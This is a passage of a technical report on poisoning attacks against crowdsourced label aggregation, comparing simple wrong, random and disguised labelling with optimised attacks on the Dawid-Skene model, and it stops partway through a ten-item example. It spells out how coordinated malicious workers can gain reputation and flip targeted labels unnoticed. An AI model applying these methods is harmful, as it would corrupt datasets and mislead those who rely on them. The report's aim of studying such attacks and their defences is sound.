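# Simple and optimised poisoning attacks on label aggregation: how much damage each does and what each must know

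## How labels are combined and what an attacker controls

Label aggregation combines several answers about the same item into one final label. A company that needs labels for thousands of photographs, tweets or product listings will often post the job on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, pay several people a small sum to label each item, and use an algorithm, called the aggregator, to settle their disagreements. Researchers call the labellers workers, a term that now includes language models, which increasingly do the same job.

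Anyone can sign up for such work, and one person can open many accounts. An attacker who controls some of the workers can therefore carry out a data poisoning attack, submitting false labels to corrupt the final ones. The attacker might follow a simple rule, such as always giving the wrong answer, or solve an optimisation problem to find the set of answers that does the most harm. Optimising takes more information and more work, and how much extra damage it does depends a good deal on how the aggregator combines the labels.

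### A small labelling job

*Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses an example with four shop listings: "iPad Two", "iPad 2nd generation", "iPhone 4" and "iPhone 4th generation". The task is to find the listings that describe the same product. Three workers judge the six possible pairs as follows.

| Pair | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
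| iPad Two / iPad 2nd generation | different | no answer | same | same |
| iPad Two / iPhone 4 | same | different | different | different |
| iPad Two / iPhone 4th generation | same | different | different | different |
| iPad 2nd generation / iPhone 4 | different | same | different | different |
| iPad 2nd generation / iPhone 4th generation | different | same | different | different |
| iPhone 4 / iPhone 4th generation | different | different | same | same |

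The aggregator receives only the three middle columns. Redundancy is the average number of labels per item, which here is about 2.8 (17 labels over six pairs).

Majority vote counts every worker equally and keeps the most common label. In this job it ties on the first pair and gets the last one wrong, because two mistaken workers outnumber the one who is right. If the honest labels on an item favour one answer by d votes, an attacker needs d + 1 malicious votes for the other answer to overturn it. That means two votes if honest workers split two to one, and eleven if they split 15 to 5.

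Worker 3 is right on all six pairs, and an aggregator can infer this without knowing the true labels. Zheng and colleagues show how with a method they call PM, which other researchers call CRH (conflict resolution on heterogeneous data). It starts with equal weights and breaks the tie on the first pair in favour of "same". Compared with these provisional labels, the workers have made three, two and one mistakes. CRH divides each count by the largest and takes the negative logarithm, which gives weights of 0, 0.41 and 1.10. On the next pass, worker 3 outvotes the other two on the last pair, and all six labels are correct.

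The gain in accuracy comes with a new weakness, since one worker can now overrule two. An attacker who could give a malicious worker that much influence would need fewer workers than under majority vote.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Most of the research on optimised attacks starts from an aggregator that is older than online crowdsourcing. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were concerned with errors in patient records, where nobody has the true answer to check the observers against. Their model estimates each observer's error rates anyway. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, set out the version for two labels, 0 and 1, which gives every worker two numbers:

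- α (alpha), the probability that the worker answers 1 when the true label is 1;
- β (beta), the probability that the worker answers 0 when the true label is 0.

These two numbers make up the worker's reliability, since a worker may make more mistakes on one label than on the other. Zheng and colleagues give the example of product matching, where a single difference shows that two listings are different products, but a worker has to check every feature before correctly answering "same". Workers on such jobs tend to do well on the different pairs and badly on the same ones. The model also includes π, the share of all items whose true label is 1.

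The calculation starts with a guess at these numbers, which can be random or come from a short test of each worker. It then alternates between two steps.

The first step estimates the labels. For each item, let A be the probability of the labels received if the truth is 1: multiply together α for every worker who answered 1 and 1 − α for every worker who answered 0. Let B be the same probability if the truth is 0, using β for every worker who answered 0 and 1 − β for every worker who answered 1. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability ω (omega) that the true label is 1:

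ω = πA / (πA + (1 − π)B)

Suppose π is 0.5, two workers with α = β = 0.6 answer 0, and one worker with α = β = 0.9 answers 1. Then A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, and ω is 0.8, so the aggregated label is 1 even though two of the three workers answered 0.

The second step re-estimates π and each worker's α and β, treating each ω as a fraction of an item. A worker's new α is the sum of ω over the items they labelled 1, divided by the sum of ω over all the items they labelled. The new β is the corresponding ratio with 1 − ω and the label 0, and the new π is the average ω. So the item above adds 0.8 to both the numerator and denominator of the lone worker's α. For the two workers who disagreed, it adds 0.8 only to the denominator, which lowers their α.

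The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Items with ω above 0.5 get the final label 1 and the rest get 0. (This alternation is the expectation-maximisation, or EM, algorithm of the 1979 title.)

The loop judges a worker's reliability by its agreement with labels the loop itself produced, without checking them against the true labels. Because the loop's labels mostly follow the majority of workers, those who contradict everyone else lose influence, which is a problem for the always-wrong attack. A disguised attack mixes correct labels with wrong ones to exploit the fact that workers gain influence by agreeing with the others, whatever their motives.

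### What one vote is worth

A simplified case shows how much influence is at stake. Suppose each worker has a single accuracy p, so that α = β = p, and suppose the two labels are equally common, so that π = 0.5. Divide ω by 1 − ω and π cancels. What remains is a product with one factor per worker: p/(1 − p) for a worker who answered 1, and (1 − p)/p for a worker who answered 0. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

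ln(ω / (1 − ω)) = sum of ln(p/(1 − p)) over workers who answered 1, minus the same sum over workers who answered 0

The final label is 1 when the total is above zero. This is a weighted vote in which each worker's label has weight ln(p/(1 − p)).

A worker with accuracy 0.5, which is no better than chance, has weight 0. At 0.8 the weight is ln 4, about 1.39, and at 0.9 it is ln 9, about 2.20, so one worker at 0.9 outweighs one worker at 0.8 but not two. Below 0.5 the weights are negative, at −1.39 for accuracy 0.2 and −2.20 for 0.1. A negative weight means that a vote for 1 counts as evidence for 0. If the aggregator correctly estimates that a worker is nearly always wrong, that worker's votes therefore make the combined labels more accurate.

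Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, trace this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other way of combining the votes makes fewer errors on average. The result assumes that workers err independently, their accuracies are known and the two labels are equally common. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the same weights for language models that vote on an answer, and adds that plain majority vote is optimal when all voters are equally accurate.

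Poisoning undermines two of the assumptions. Malicious workers take their answers from one attacker, so they do not err independently. A real aggregator also has to estimate p from labels that include the attacker's. Berend and Kontorovich note that a worker with few labels may well have an estimated accuracy of exactly 0 or 1, for which the formula gives an infinite weight.

### Other aggregators

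Several other aggregators appear repeatedly in the attack experiments. ZenCrowd is the Dawid-Skene model with one accuracy per worker in place of α and β, so it votes with the weights just derived. KOS, named after Karger, Oh and Shah, passes estimates back and forth between workers and items and finishes with a weighted vote. CRH, the method from the iPad example, gives more weight to workers whose answers are closer to the current labels. Neural aggregators such as LAA-S train one network to compress all the labels on an item into a single label and a second network to reconstruct the originals from it. They keep no explicit score for each worker.

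Newer neural aggregators have since appeared, but the older methods are still widely used. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) examined majority vote, the Dawid-Skene model and CrowdFM, a recent network pretrained on synthetic data, using 39 datasets with human labels as well as crowds of language models. They found that the Dawid-Skene model tends to be overconfident, with ω values closer to 0 or 1 than its accuracy justifies. A confident final label is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the item.

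### What the attacker has, wants and knows

Studies usually assume that the attacker chooses every label its own workers give and cannot change anyone else's. The attacker's strength then depends on how many workers it has and how many items each one labels. Miao and colleagues let malicious workers make up between 3% and 27% of the crowd, each labelling as many items as the average honest worker. Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested shares of up to 60%.

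*Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead fixes the total number of labels the attacker can submit and lets the attacker choose which items to label. It uses at most five malicious workers, but the attack can still be large because each of them labels many items. In one test, a single malicious worker joins 176 honest ones and labels up to 40% of 8,315 items. At 40%, that worker is under 1% of the workers but supplies about 12% of the labels.

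Attackers also differ in whether they want to corrupt as many final labels as possible (an untargeted attack) or only a chosen few (a targeted attack). A targeted attacker may not mind if the rest are right. Tahmasebian and colleagues give the example of Waze, a navigation service that relies on drivers' traffic reports. Someone who wants a quiet road home only has to make Waze show heavy traffic on that road.

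Attackers also differ in what they know. With full knowledge, the attacker knows which aggregator is in use and has every honest label, perhaps from eavesdropping on traffic between the workers and the platform. With no knowledge, it sees only the items assigned to its own workers. Partial knowledge is anything in between. The attacker may know the aggregator but have honest labels for only some of the items, or it may have honest labels but not know the aggregator. In the second case, it can optimise its attack against a substitute aggregator and hope that the attack also works on the real one.

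The literature often uses white-box, grey-box and black-box to mean full, partial and no knowledge, but not consistently. Tahmasebian and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker that knows only its assigned items. In the title of Chen and colleagues' paper, "black box" refers only to the aggregator. Their attacker reads honest labels, which counts as partial knowledge in this report and puts it in a much stronger position than Tahmasebian and colleagues' black-box attacker.

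### Three ways to measure damage

Each of these three papers measures damage differently.

- Accuracy is the share of all items whose final label matches the truth. Tahmasebian and colleagues use it, and for targeted attacks they also compute it over the targeted items alone. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack.
- Change rate is the share of all items whose final label after the attack differs from the one before. Miao and colleagues use it.
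- Attack success rate, which Chen and colleagues use, starts from the items that the aggregator had right before the attack, and is the share of those that it now gets wrong.

The change rate is practical because it can be calculated without knowing the true labels. An attacker with full knowledge can compute it, and so can a researcher whose dataset lacks reliable answers. Tahmasebian and colleagues object that some of the changes may be corrections. When there are only two possible labels, changing a wrong label always corrects it.

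The same attack can produce different figures for change rate, attack success rate and loss of accuracy. Suppose the aggregator has eight of ten items right before the attack, and the attack changes three final labels, two that were right and one that was wrong. The change rate is 3 in 10, or 30%, and the attack success rate is 2 in 8, or 25%. Accuracy falls by only 10 points, from 80% to 70%, because the attack corrects one label while making two wrong.

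For two labels, the fall in accuracy equals the change rate minus twice the share of items that the attack corrected. Without that share, one figure cannot be converted into the other, so a change rate from one paper cannot be compared directly with a success rate from another. Comparisons between attacks within a single paper are safer if they use the same measure, dataset and aggregator.

### The datasets

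Three collections of real labels come up repeatedly in the experiments. The counts below are for honest workers only, before any attack.

| Dataset | Items | Workers | Labels | Labels per item | Labels per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product (also called ER) | 8,315 | 176 | 24,945 | 3 | 142 |
| Sentiment (also called PosSent) | 1,000 | 85 | 20,000 | 20 | 235 |
| Duchenne Smile | 2,134 | 64 | 17,729 | about 8 | 277 |

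The Product dataset is a full-scale version of the iPad job, in which workers judge whether two listings describe the same product. Each item has only three labels, so an attacker has little to overcome. About 88% of the pairs are different products, so an aggregator that always answered "different" would be about 88% accurate. Majority vote scored only slightly higher, at 89.66%, in tests by Zheng and colleagues, and the Dawid-Skene model scored 93.66%. Because matching pairs are so few, small differences in accuracy can hide large differences in how many of them an aggregator finds.

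The task in the Sentiment dataset is to judge whether a tweet is positive about a company. The labels are nearly balanced, and each tweet has 20 answers, which makes them harder to outvote than in the other two datasets. Without an attack, majority vote labels 93.31% of the tweets correctly and the Dawid-Skene model 96.00%. The Dawid-Skene model therefore gets 40 labels wrong, so a change rate of up to 4% could in principle consist entirely of corrections.

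In Duchenne Smile, workers look at a photograph of a face and decide whether the smile is one of enjoyment, which tightens the muscle around the eyes, or merely social. *Crowd Labeling*, a 2013 survey of aggregation methods, found that only 62.4% of the labels were correct on the 159 photographs left after dropping those with no known truth or no crowd labels. *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability* (2014) likewise describes a set of 160 photographs that two certified experts had judged. Most of the 2,134 items that Miao and colleagues used therefore probably have no expert answer. If so, the change rate is the only one of the three measures that can be computed over the whole set, and nobody can tell how many of the changed labels were corrections on Duchenne Smile, where the honest labels are at their worst.

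## Simple attacks with wrong, random or partly correct answers

An attacker can do harm without seeing anyone else's labels or solving an optimisation problem. It can have its workers always answer wrongly, answer at random, or answer some items correctly and the rest wrongly. Which of these does the most damage depends on whether the aggregator treats all workers alike or weights them by reliability.

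### Wrong and random answers against majority vote

Suppose five honest workers judge an item with two possible labels, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Majority vote picks the true label if at least three of the five are right. The probability of that is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942

where the three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five workers are right.

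If two always-wrong workers join, the true label needs four of the seven votes, all from honest workers. Only the last two terms then count, so accuracy drops from 94.2% to 73.7%. Two workers who answer at random lower accuracy only to 90.4%, because half of their votes are correct on average. With six malicious workers, majority vote gets every item wrong if they always answer wrongly, but is still right 84.0% of the time if they answer at random.

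When an aggregator counts every vote equally, regardless of the worker's earlier answers, an untargeted attacker can do no better than answer wrongly every time. A correct answer would not give the worker's later votes more weight, and it would add a vote for the correct label. If there are more than two labels, the malicious workers also need to agree on which wrong label to give, because votes for different wrong labels are counted separately.

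Kurve, Miller and Kesidis (2013), in *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty*, simulated workers who answer at random and workers who are always wrong. When 10% of the crowd answered at random and the rest were always right, an average of 6.9 final labels were wrong. Raising the random share to 30% increased that average to 9.6, while adding 20% always-wrong workers instead increased it to 13.8. The always-wrong workers picked among the wrong labels at random, so a coordinated group would probably have done more damage.

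To always give a wrong answer, an attacker must know the right one. An attacker who judges items no better than an honest worker and then reverses its judgement will be right by accident 20% of the time. Two such attackers lower the majority vote's accuracy to 81.3%, compared with 73.7% for two attackers who are always wrong.

### Why reliability weighting defeats the always-wrong attack

Under the weighted vote, a worker who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. The two malicious workers who reverse their own judgement have an accuracy of 0.2, so each gets a weight of −1.39, compared with 1.39 for an honest worker. If the aggregator is given these accuracies, the two malicious workers help it as much as two more honest workers would, raising its accuracy from 94.2% with five workers to 96.7% with seven.

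An attacker who knows the truth and always answers wrongly is even less effective. With two labels, a single such worker reveals the right answer to every item, because it is always the label the worker didn't choose. Random workers have weight 0 and don't affect the result.

This effect weakens as the number of possible labels grows. If there are five, knowing that one is wrong still leaves four. Kurve and colleagues handle this by spreading the weight of a negatively weighted worker over the labels that worker did not choose. They also built a fuller model that estimates each worker's skill and intention (honest or malicious) separately and uses both to infer the labels.

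The researchers tested the model on simulated crowds of 100 workers, each a classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits. There were five possible digits, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The weakest crowd averaged only 24%, although it contained a few excellent workers. The researchers then replaced 10% of the workers with malicious ones of the same skill, who avoided the right answer on items they could solve and guessed on the rest. In batches of 100 items, the attack increased majority vote's errors from 23.8 to 45.2 but reduced the model of intention's errors from 9.4 to 5.2.

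It did not always work. On a dataset of skin diseases, with a crowd whose average accuracy was 19.7%, the same replacement raised the model's errors from 24.2 to 32.4. A simpler method that merely allowed negative weights did far worse, with errors rising from 15.8 to 50.8. With so few competent workers, an aggregator has trouble distinguishing workers who contradict the truth from those who contradict the crowd's mistakes. Ten items with known answers fixed this for the fuller model, which then made 8.6 errors without the attack and 7.4 with it.

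### When the aggregator sides with the attacker

A real aggregator has to estimate workers' reliability from labels it inferred itself, so enough malicious workers can make it rate them as reliable and honest workers as unreliable. A simplified version of the Dawid-Skene loop shows how this happens. In this version, every worker labels every item, each worker has a single accuracy, and each pass assigns every item a definite label. The loop starts from majority vote and breaks ties at random.

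When three malicious workers who always answer wrongly join the five honest ones, majority vote labels 53.2% of items correctly. Each malicious worker agrees with 46.8% of these provisional labels and gets a weight of −0.13, while each honest worker agrees with 65.1% and gets a weight of 0.62. The honest workers therefore decide the next round of labels, which lowers the malicious workers' agreement to about 6% and their weight to −2.79. In the following round, the malicious workers' votes, reversed by their negative weight, determine every label correctly.

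With four always-wrong workers, majority vote is initially right on only 32.8% of items. The malicious workers agree with 67.2% of these provisional labels and the honest ones with 52.8%, so each malicious worker gets a weight of 0.72 and each honest one 0.11. The four malicious workers together outweigh the five honest ones, so their answers become the labels for every item on the next pass. The loop ends with every label wrong and estimated accuracies of 100% for the malicious workers and 20% for the honest ones.

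| Always-wrong workers beside five honest ones | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of the weighted loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 2 | 73.7% | 100% |
| 3 | 53.2% | 100% |
| 4 | 32.8% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

The malicious workers take over while still in the minority because they always agree with one another, whereas honest workers make mistakes on different items.

The labels alone cannot show which workers are honest and which are lying. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) explain why for a related family of aggregators, which give each worker an ability and each item a difficulty. If you swap the two labels on every item and reverse the sign of every ability and difficulty, the model fits the data equally well. The Dawid-Skene model has the same symmetry. The honest workers in one solution are the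 liars in the other, and only the starting point determines which solution the aggregator reaches. Wullschleger and colleagues start from majority vote and expect the flipped solution mainly when more than half of all labels are wrong.

The table fits that rule. With three always-wrong workers, on average four of the eight labels on an item are wrong, and with four such workers, five of the nine are wrong. If honest workers have accuracy a, more than half of the labels are wrong once the malicious share of the crowd exceeds 1 − 1/(2a). This threshold is 37.5% for an accuracy of 0.8 but only 16.7% for 0.6. On the checked part of Duchenne Smile, where 62.4% of the honest labels were correct, the threshold would be about 20%.

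This is a rough guide, because an aggregator can rely more on the honest workers who are better than average. In the tests by Tahmasebian and colleagues, honest workers had an average reliability of about 0.8 on both Product and Sentiment. The Dawid-Skene model, KOS and CRH resisted small numbers of always-wrong workers, but their accuracy fell to 0 at some point after the share of such workers passed 40% to 50%.

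*Confident in the Crowd* (2021) describes a simulation with a similar limit, in which up to 40 malicious workers joined 40 ordinary workers and 5 experts. Two probabilistic aggregators kept their accuracy until about 35% of the crowd was malicious, though their results varied increasingly between runs. A weighted majority vote did badly, and once about 30% of the crowd was malicious, it was less accurate than an unweighted vote. So weighting workers does not by itself protect against an attack that can distort the weights.

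### Random answers and careless workers

Answering at random is the weakest of the simple attacks, but it needs no knowledge of the items. Many workers also answer at random without meaning any harm.

Wullschleger and colleagues tested random answers on Dopanim, a collection of photographs of easily confused animal species. Twenty people had sorted roughly 10,000 photographs into 15 species, giving each photograph about five labels. The researchers replaced all the labels from up to half of these people with random ones and ran the aggregators again. A few such workers did little harm to any aggregator. The advantage of the reliability-based methods over majority vote grew with the number of such workers. The Dawid-Skene model did better than the item response models when few workers were affected, and worse when many were.

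They call these workers adversarial, but the test is mild. Their procedure flips labels when there are only two, but on Dopanim it drew a new label uniformly from the 15 species. Two randomised workers would therefore agree on a photograph only one time in 15, so they could rarely outvote anyone. The aggregators also had plenty of evidence about each worker, with about 2,600 labels per person. The results are weak evidence about a group that agrees on its wrong answers.

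In *Brexit Means Brexit*, Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) ran into careless workers. They paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to decide whether Reddit posts and comments supported Brexit, opposed it or did neither, with eight workers for each text. Workers needed at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate. In a trial batch, 79.8% of labels matched the majority label for their text. This fell to 74.6% and then 71.0% in the first two full batches, of 1,000 texts each.

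Rizoiu and colleagues looked through the labels and found a few very active workers who had not read the texts. To get through more work, some answered at random and others followed a fixed rule. Requiring high approval ratings had not excluded them, because people who post jobs are often reluctant to reject work. The researchers removed everyone who agreed with the majority of the other workers less than 25% of the time, and had the affected texts relabelled. Agreement rose to 86.6% in the first batch and 90.8% in the second.

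Those figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the repair because they leave out texts on which fewer than five of the eight workers agreed. In the second batch, that was about two thirds of the texts even after relabelling. Over all texts, agreement rose from 67.1% to 75.7% in the first batch and from 59.7% to 71.6% in the second, which is still a large effect for a few people to have.

Rizoiu and colleagues call the workers malicious, but saving effort is a different motive from corrupting the labels. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, distinguish honest workers, who can be unreliable, from adversarial workers, who may follow any strategy. Careless workers do not choose which items to get wrong or coordinate to make their wrong answers win. The Reddit case is therefore good evidence that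 bad workers can pass the usual entry checks, but it is weak evidence of how much damage an attacker would do afterwards.

Fixed answers can be harder to spot than random ones. In the final Reddit dataset, 78% of texts had the label "neither". A worker who always chose "neither" would agree with the majority most of the time and pass the 25% test easily. A worker choosing uniformly at random among the three labels would agree about a third of the time, and could pass it too.

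Some aggregators give a high weight to a worker who always chooses the more common label. On the Product dataset, a worker who always answers "different" is right about 88% of the time. An aggregator that keeps one accuracy per worker, such as ZenCrowd, would give that worker a weight of about 1.99, more than an honest worker of accuracy 0.8. An attacker who wanted to hide matching products could use this rule against such an aggregator without reading any listings. The Dawid-Skene model estimates a worker's accuracy separately for each label, so it gives no weight to the answer of a worker who says "different" whatever the truth is.

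### Disguise spread over all items

A malicious worker can disguise an attack by answering most items correctly and the rest wrongly. Tahmasebian and colleagues describe the amount of disguise with a disguise probability, γ (gamma). On each item, the worker behaves honestly with probability γ and maliciously with probability 1 − γ. If honest answers are always right and malicious answers are always wrong, the worker's accuracy is γ. Setting γ to 0 gives the always-wrong attack, and a γ of 0.5 looks like guessing.

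When the aggregator uses majority vote, malicious workers who disguise themselves by giving some correct answers waste those votes, as Tahmasebian and colleagues also found in their tests. When the aggregator weights workers, correct answers can increase the influence of a malicious worker's wrong ones. But this disguise never helps the attack if the malicious workers err at random and the aggregator knows how often they do.

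To see why, let a worker have accuracy q and weight ln(q/(1 − q)). With probability q the worker adds this weight to the side of the truth, and with probability 1 − q to the other side. The average contribution towards the truth is

q ln(q/(1 − q)) − (1 − q) ln(q/(1 − q)) = (2q − 1) ln(q/(1 − q))

Both factors are positive above q = 0.5 and negative below it, so their product is never negative. It is 0.83 for an accuracy of 0.8 or 0.2, 0.08 for 0.6, and 0 for 0.5. As a disguised worker's influence grows, it supports the right label more often.

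Berend and Kontorovich add up these contributions over all workers and call half the total the committee potential, Φ (phi). They prove that, under the assumptions of the optimal rule, the weighted vote errs with probability at most exp(−Φ/2). Adding a worker never lowers Φ. More simply, an aggregator that makes the best possible use of its information cannot do worse with an extra worker, because it could always ignore that worker.

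Untargeted disguise can therefore harm such an aggregator only if it distorts the aggregator's estimates of the workers' reliability or if the workers coordinate their errors.

If the aggregator misjudges a worker's reliability, the two factors can have opposite signs. For example, if it estimates the worker's accuracy at 0.8 when it is really 0.4, the average contribution is (2 × 0.4 − 1) × ln(0.8/0.2) = −0.28, which helps the attacker. This could happen if the aggregator estimates accuracy from a short test, which a malicious worker answers correctly before changing behaviour.

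Coordinated errors can make the final labels less accurate even if the aggregator estimates every worker's accuracy correctly. Suppose three malicious workers join the five honest ones. All eight are right on 80% of items and so get equal weight, but the three malicious workers always give the same answers as each other. If they made their mistakes independently, they would raise the accuracy of the final labels from 94.2% to 96.7%. Because they are all wrong on the same 20% of items, they lower it to 90.4%. The aggregator counts their shared answer three times, although it carries no more information than one worker's answer.

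The damage is greater if the aggregator has to estimate the accuracies. In the simplified loop described earlier, the three workers agree with 89% of the provisional labels, because those labels match their answers on many of the items they get wrong. This raises each of their weights to 2.10, while each honest worker's weight falls to 1.22. The three together then outweigh all five honest workers, so the loop uses their answer for every item and accuracy ends at 80%.

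If the three workers are wrong on the same 40% of items, the loop again converges on their answers, and accuracy falls to 60%. If they are wrong on 60%, they no longer gain enough influence, and accuracy returns to 94.2%. Three workers who are always wrong raise it to 100%, as the table above shows. An attacker with three workers therefore does the most damage at an intermediate error rate, although the exact rate depends on the aggregator and the crowd.

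Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, tested coordinated disguise in a larger simulation, with 60 workers, 5,000 items and three possible labels. Each worker labelled about a fifth of the items. The malicious workers all gave the same wrong label on a randomly chosen half of the items and the true label on the other half. As their share grew, the accuracy of the Dawid-Skene model dropped quickly to 0.5. This is the accuracy one would expect if the model had started to output the malicious workers' labels, which were correct for half of the items. The accuracy of majority vote fell more slowly and stayed above that of the Dawid-Skene model until half of the workers were malicious.

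They also tried a more realistic disguise, in which the malicious workers made independent mistakes, as honest workers would, on the half of the items they were not attacking. The Dawid-Skene model then stayed accurate until about 20% of the workers were malicious, after which it became the least accurate of the methods they compared. Perfect answers seem to have been the more effective disguise, probably because they made the malicious workers look more reliable than the honest ones. But perfect answers would also look suspicious to anyone checking whether some workers agree too often.

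### Disguise with a few targets

Disguise is most useful to an attacker who targets only a few items. The attacker's workers answer all other items correctly, so they appear highly reliable and their wrong answers on the targets carry more weight. Their errors coincide by design because they all lie on the same items.

Suppose the targets are 10% of the items. A malicious worker who is wrong on these and right on the rest has an accuracy of 0.9 and a weight of 2.20, while an honest worker with an accuracy of 0.8 has a weight of 1.39. If two such malicious workers and three honest workers label a target, and all three honest workers give the right answer, the wrong label still wins by a combined weight of 4.39 to 4.16. Majority vote would have kept the right label by three votes to two.

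The advantage shrinks as the attacker adds targets. The table shows the weight of one malicious worker, and how many such workers are needed to overrule three honest workers who agree, if the aggregator weights each worker according to their overall accuracy.

| Share of items targeted | Weight of one malicious worker | Malicious workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.60 | 1 |
| 5% | 2.94 | 2 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 2 |
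| 20% | 1.39 | 4 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 5 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 11 |

Under majority vote, the attack always needs four malicious workers. Weighting workers by reliability therefore reduces the number needed when there are few targets and increases it when there are many. At 40%, two malicious workers could not overrule even one honest worker.

These calculations from the model assume that the aggregator already knows the workers' accuracies. An aggregator that estimates accuracies from its own labels gives the attacker more weight, because it counts each target the attacker wins as a correct answer. In the simplified loop, with two malicious and three honest workers on every item, the malicious workers start with an estimated accuracy of 94% when 10% of the items are targets. They win every target, and the loop then treats them as infallible. When 40% of the items are targets, they keep a weight of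 1.33, which is more than the table suggests but still too little to overrule three honest workers who agree.

This attack does not show up in overall accuracy. Three honest workers alone would produce correct labels on 89.6% of items. After the attack on 10% of the items, overall accuracy is 90%, because the malicious workers correct the honest workers' mistakes on all the other items. Every remaining error is on an item that the attacker chose. Tahmasebian and colleagues saw the same pattern on real labels, where the Dawid-Skene model kept a high overall accuracy while getting the targeted items wrong. They also found that the attack weakened when it had too many targets.

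An attacker can also choose which items to attack by their difficulty. Kurve and colleagues describe a "crafty" adversary that answers easy items correctly and answers incorrectly only on harder ones that it could have solved. They did not test this strategy, but the reasoning is sound. Honest workers disagree more on hard items, so the attacker needs less weight to change the result, and its wrong answers look like honest workers' mistakes.

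## Attacks computed by optimisation

An attacker who can read the honest labels can see where honest workers disagree, and so doesn't have to guess which items are hard. The attacker can also run the aggregator on any set of malicious labels and count how many final labels change. The best attack is the set that changes the most final labels. If two malicious workers label ten items each, there are 2²⁰ possible sets, about a million, and a computer can try them all. At 250 items each there are 2⁵⁰⁰, which is too many to try, so the attacker needs a way to improve a set of labels step by step.

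Miao and colleagues published such a method for the Dawid-Skene model in 2018, and later optimised attacks largely follow its plan.

### What the attacker maximises

The attacker has full knowledge, but the platform decides which items each malicious worker sees, so the attacker chooses only the answers. Miao and colleagues score a set of answers as

number of final labels changed + λ × (sum of α + β over the malicious workers)

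Neither α nor β can exceed 1, so each malicious worker can add at most 2 to the sum. λ (lambda) sets the weight of reputation relative to damage. The experiments use λ = 1, so one perfectly trusted malicious worker counts as much as two changed labels.

Both parts of the score depend on the estimates that the Dawid-Skene loop converges to once the attacker adds the malicious labels, and changing a single answer can shift every estimate. The attacker therefore has to run the whole fitting procedure to score one candidate set. This is a bi-level problem, in which the upper level chooses the malicious labels and the lower level, a constraint on the upper one, is the aggregator's search for the most likely labels and error rates.

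### How the search works

The attacker cannot choose the malicious labels by the usual method for optimising a large set of numbers, which is to find small changes that raise the score and make them. The score here is the count of changed labels, which moves in whole steps, so a small change usually has no effect on it. The malicious labels can also only be 0 or 1, so they cannot change by small amounts.

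Miao and colleagues deal with the count by replacing it with a smooth curve. Let ω be the probability that an item's true label is 1 before the attack, and ω′ the same probability afterwards. The product (ω − 0.5)(ω′ − 0.5) is positive if the final label stays the same and negative if it changes. Each item then contributes

1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(ω − 0.5)(ω′ − 0.5)))

where θ (theta) sets the steepness and equals 100 in the experiments. Suppose ω was 0.9. If the attack brings it down to 0.6, the item contributes 0.02. At 0.5 it contributes 0.5, and at 0.4 it contributes 0.98. The curve thus gives partial credit for progress towards a change. It is less accurate for items that were nearly tied to begin with: if ω goes from 0.55 to 0.4, the label has changed, but the item contributes only 0.62.

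They let each label take any value from 0 to 1 and treat that value as the probability that the worker answers 1. The search then runs as follows.

1. Start from random labels or some fixed choice.
2. Round the malicious labels to 0 or 1 and fit the Dawid-Skene model to all the labels, honest and malicious.
3. Hold the fitted α, β and π still, and move every malicious label a small step in the direction that raises the smooth score. If a value leaves the range from 0 to 1, put it back at the nearer end.
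4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels hardly move. Then round each label at 0.5 and submit it.

The third step, known as projected gradient ascent, is where the disguise comes from. The formulas simplify to show why. If a malicious label x moves slightly, ω′ changes at the rate

ω′(1 − ω′) × [ln(α/(1 − α)) + ln(β/(1 − β))]

For a worker with α = β, the bracket is twice the voting weight derived earlier. The rate is high when ω′ is near 0.5 and the worker has a good reputation. It is close to zero when the honest workers' labels already leave little doubt about the item's label.

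Suppose a malicious worker with α = β = 0.8 labels 277 items, half of them 1 and half 0. On a contested item, with ω = 0.7 and ω′ = 0.6, the slope of the first part of the score is about 1.4 and favours dissent, while the slope of the reliability part is about 0.001 and favours agreement, so the worker dissents. On a settled item, with both probabilities at 0.99, the first slope is practically zero and the second is 0.007, so the worker agrees. The two slopes therefore make the worker honest on most items and dishonest on the close ones, without an explicit rule to that effect in the search.

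Miao and colleagues present the reliability term as a way to avoid detection, but it also helps the attack do damage. Because step 3 holds α and β fixed, its estimate of the damage leaves out the influence a worker gains on other items by agreeing on one. For a worker with positive weight, only the λ term in this step rewards agreement.

The search finds good answers but not necessarily the best ones, because it climbs from its starting point to the nearest peak, which may not be the highest. The fitting in step 2 can also settle on a poor solution, step 3 follows only an approximate slope, and the final rounding can undo a change that depended on fractional values such as 0.45. Bi-level problems are NP-hard in general, as Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) note in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.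 The damage in these experiments is therefore a lower limit on what a fully informed attacker could do with the same workers.

### A ten-item example

A small example shows what the search has to find. Ten items have three honest labels each. The honest workers all label six of the items correctly and split two to one in favour of the correct label on the other four. Without an attack, every final label is correct. Two malicious workers then label all ten items and always agree with each other.

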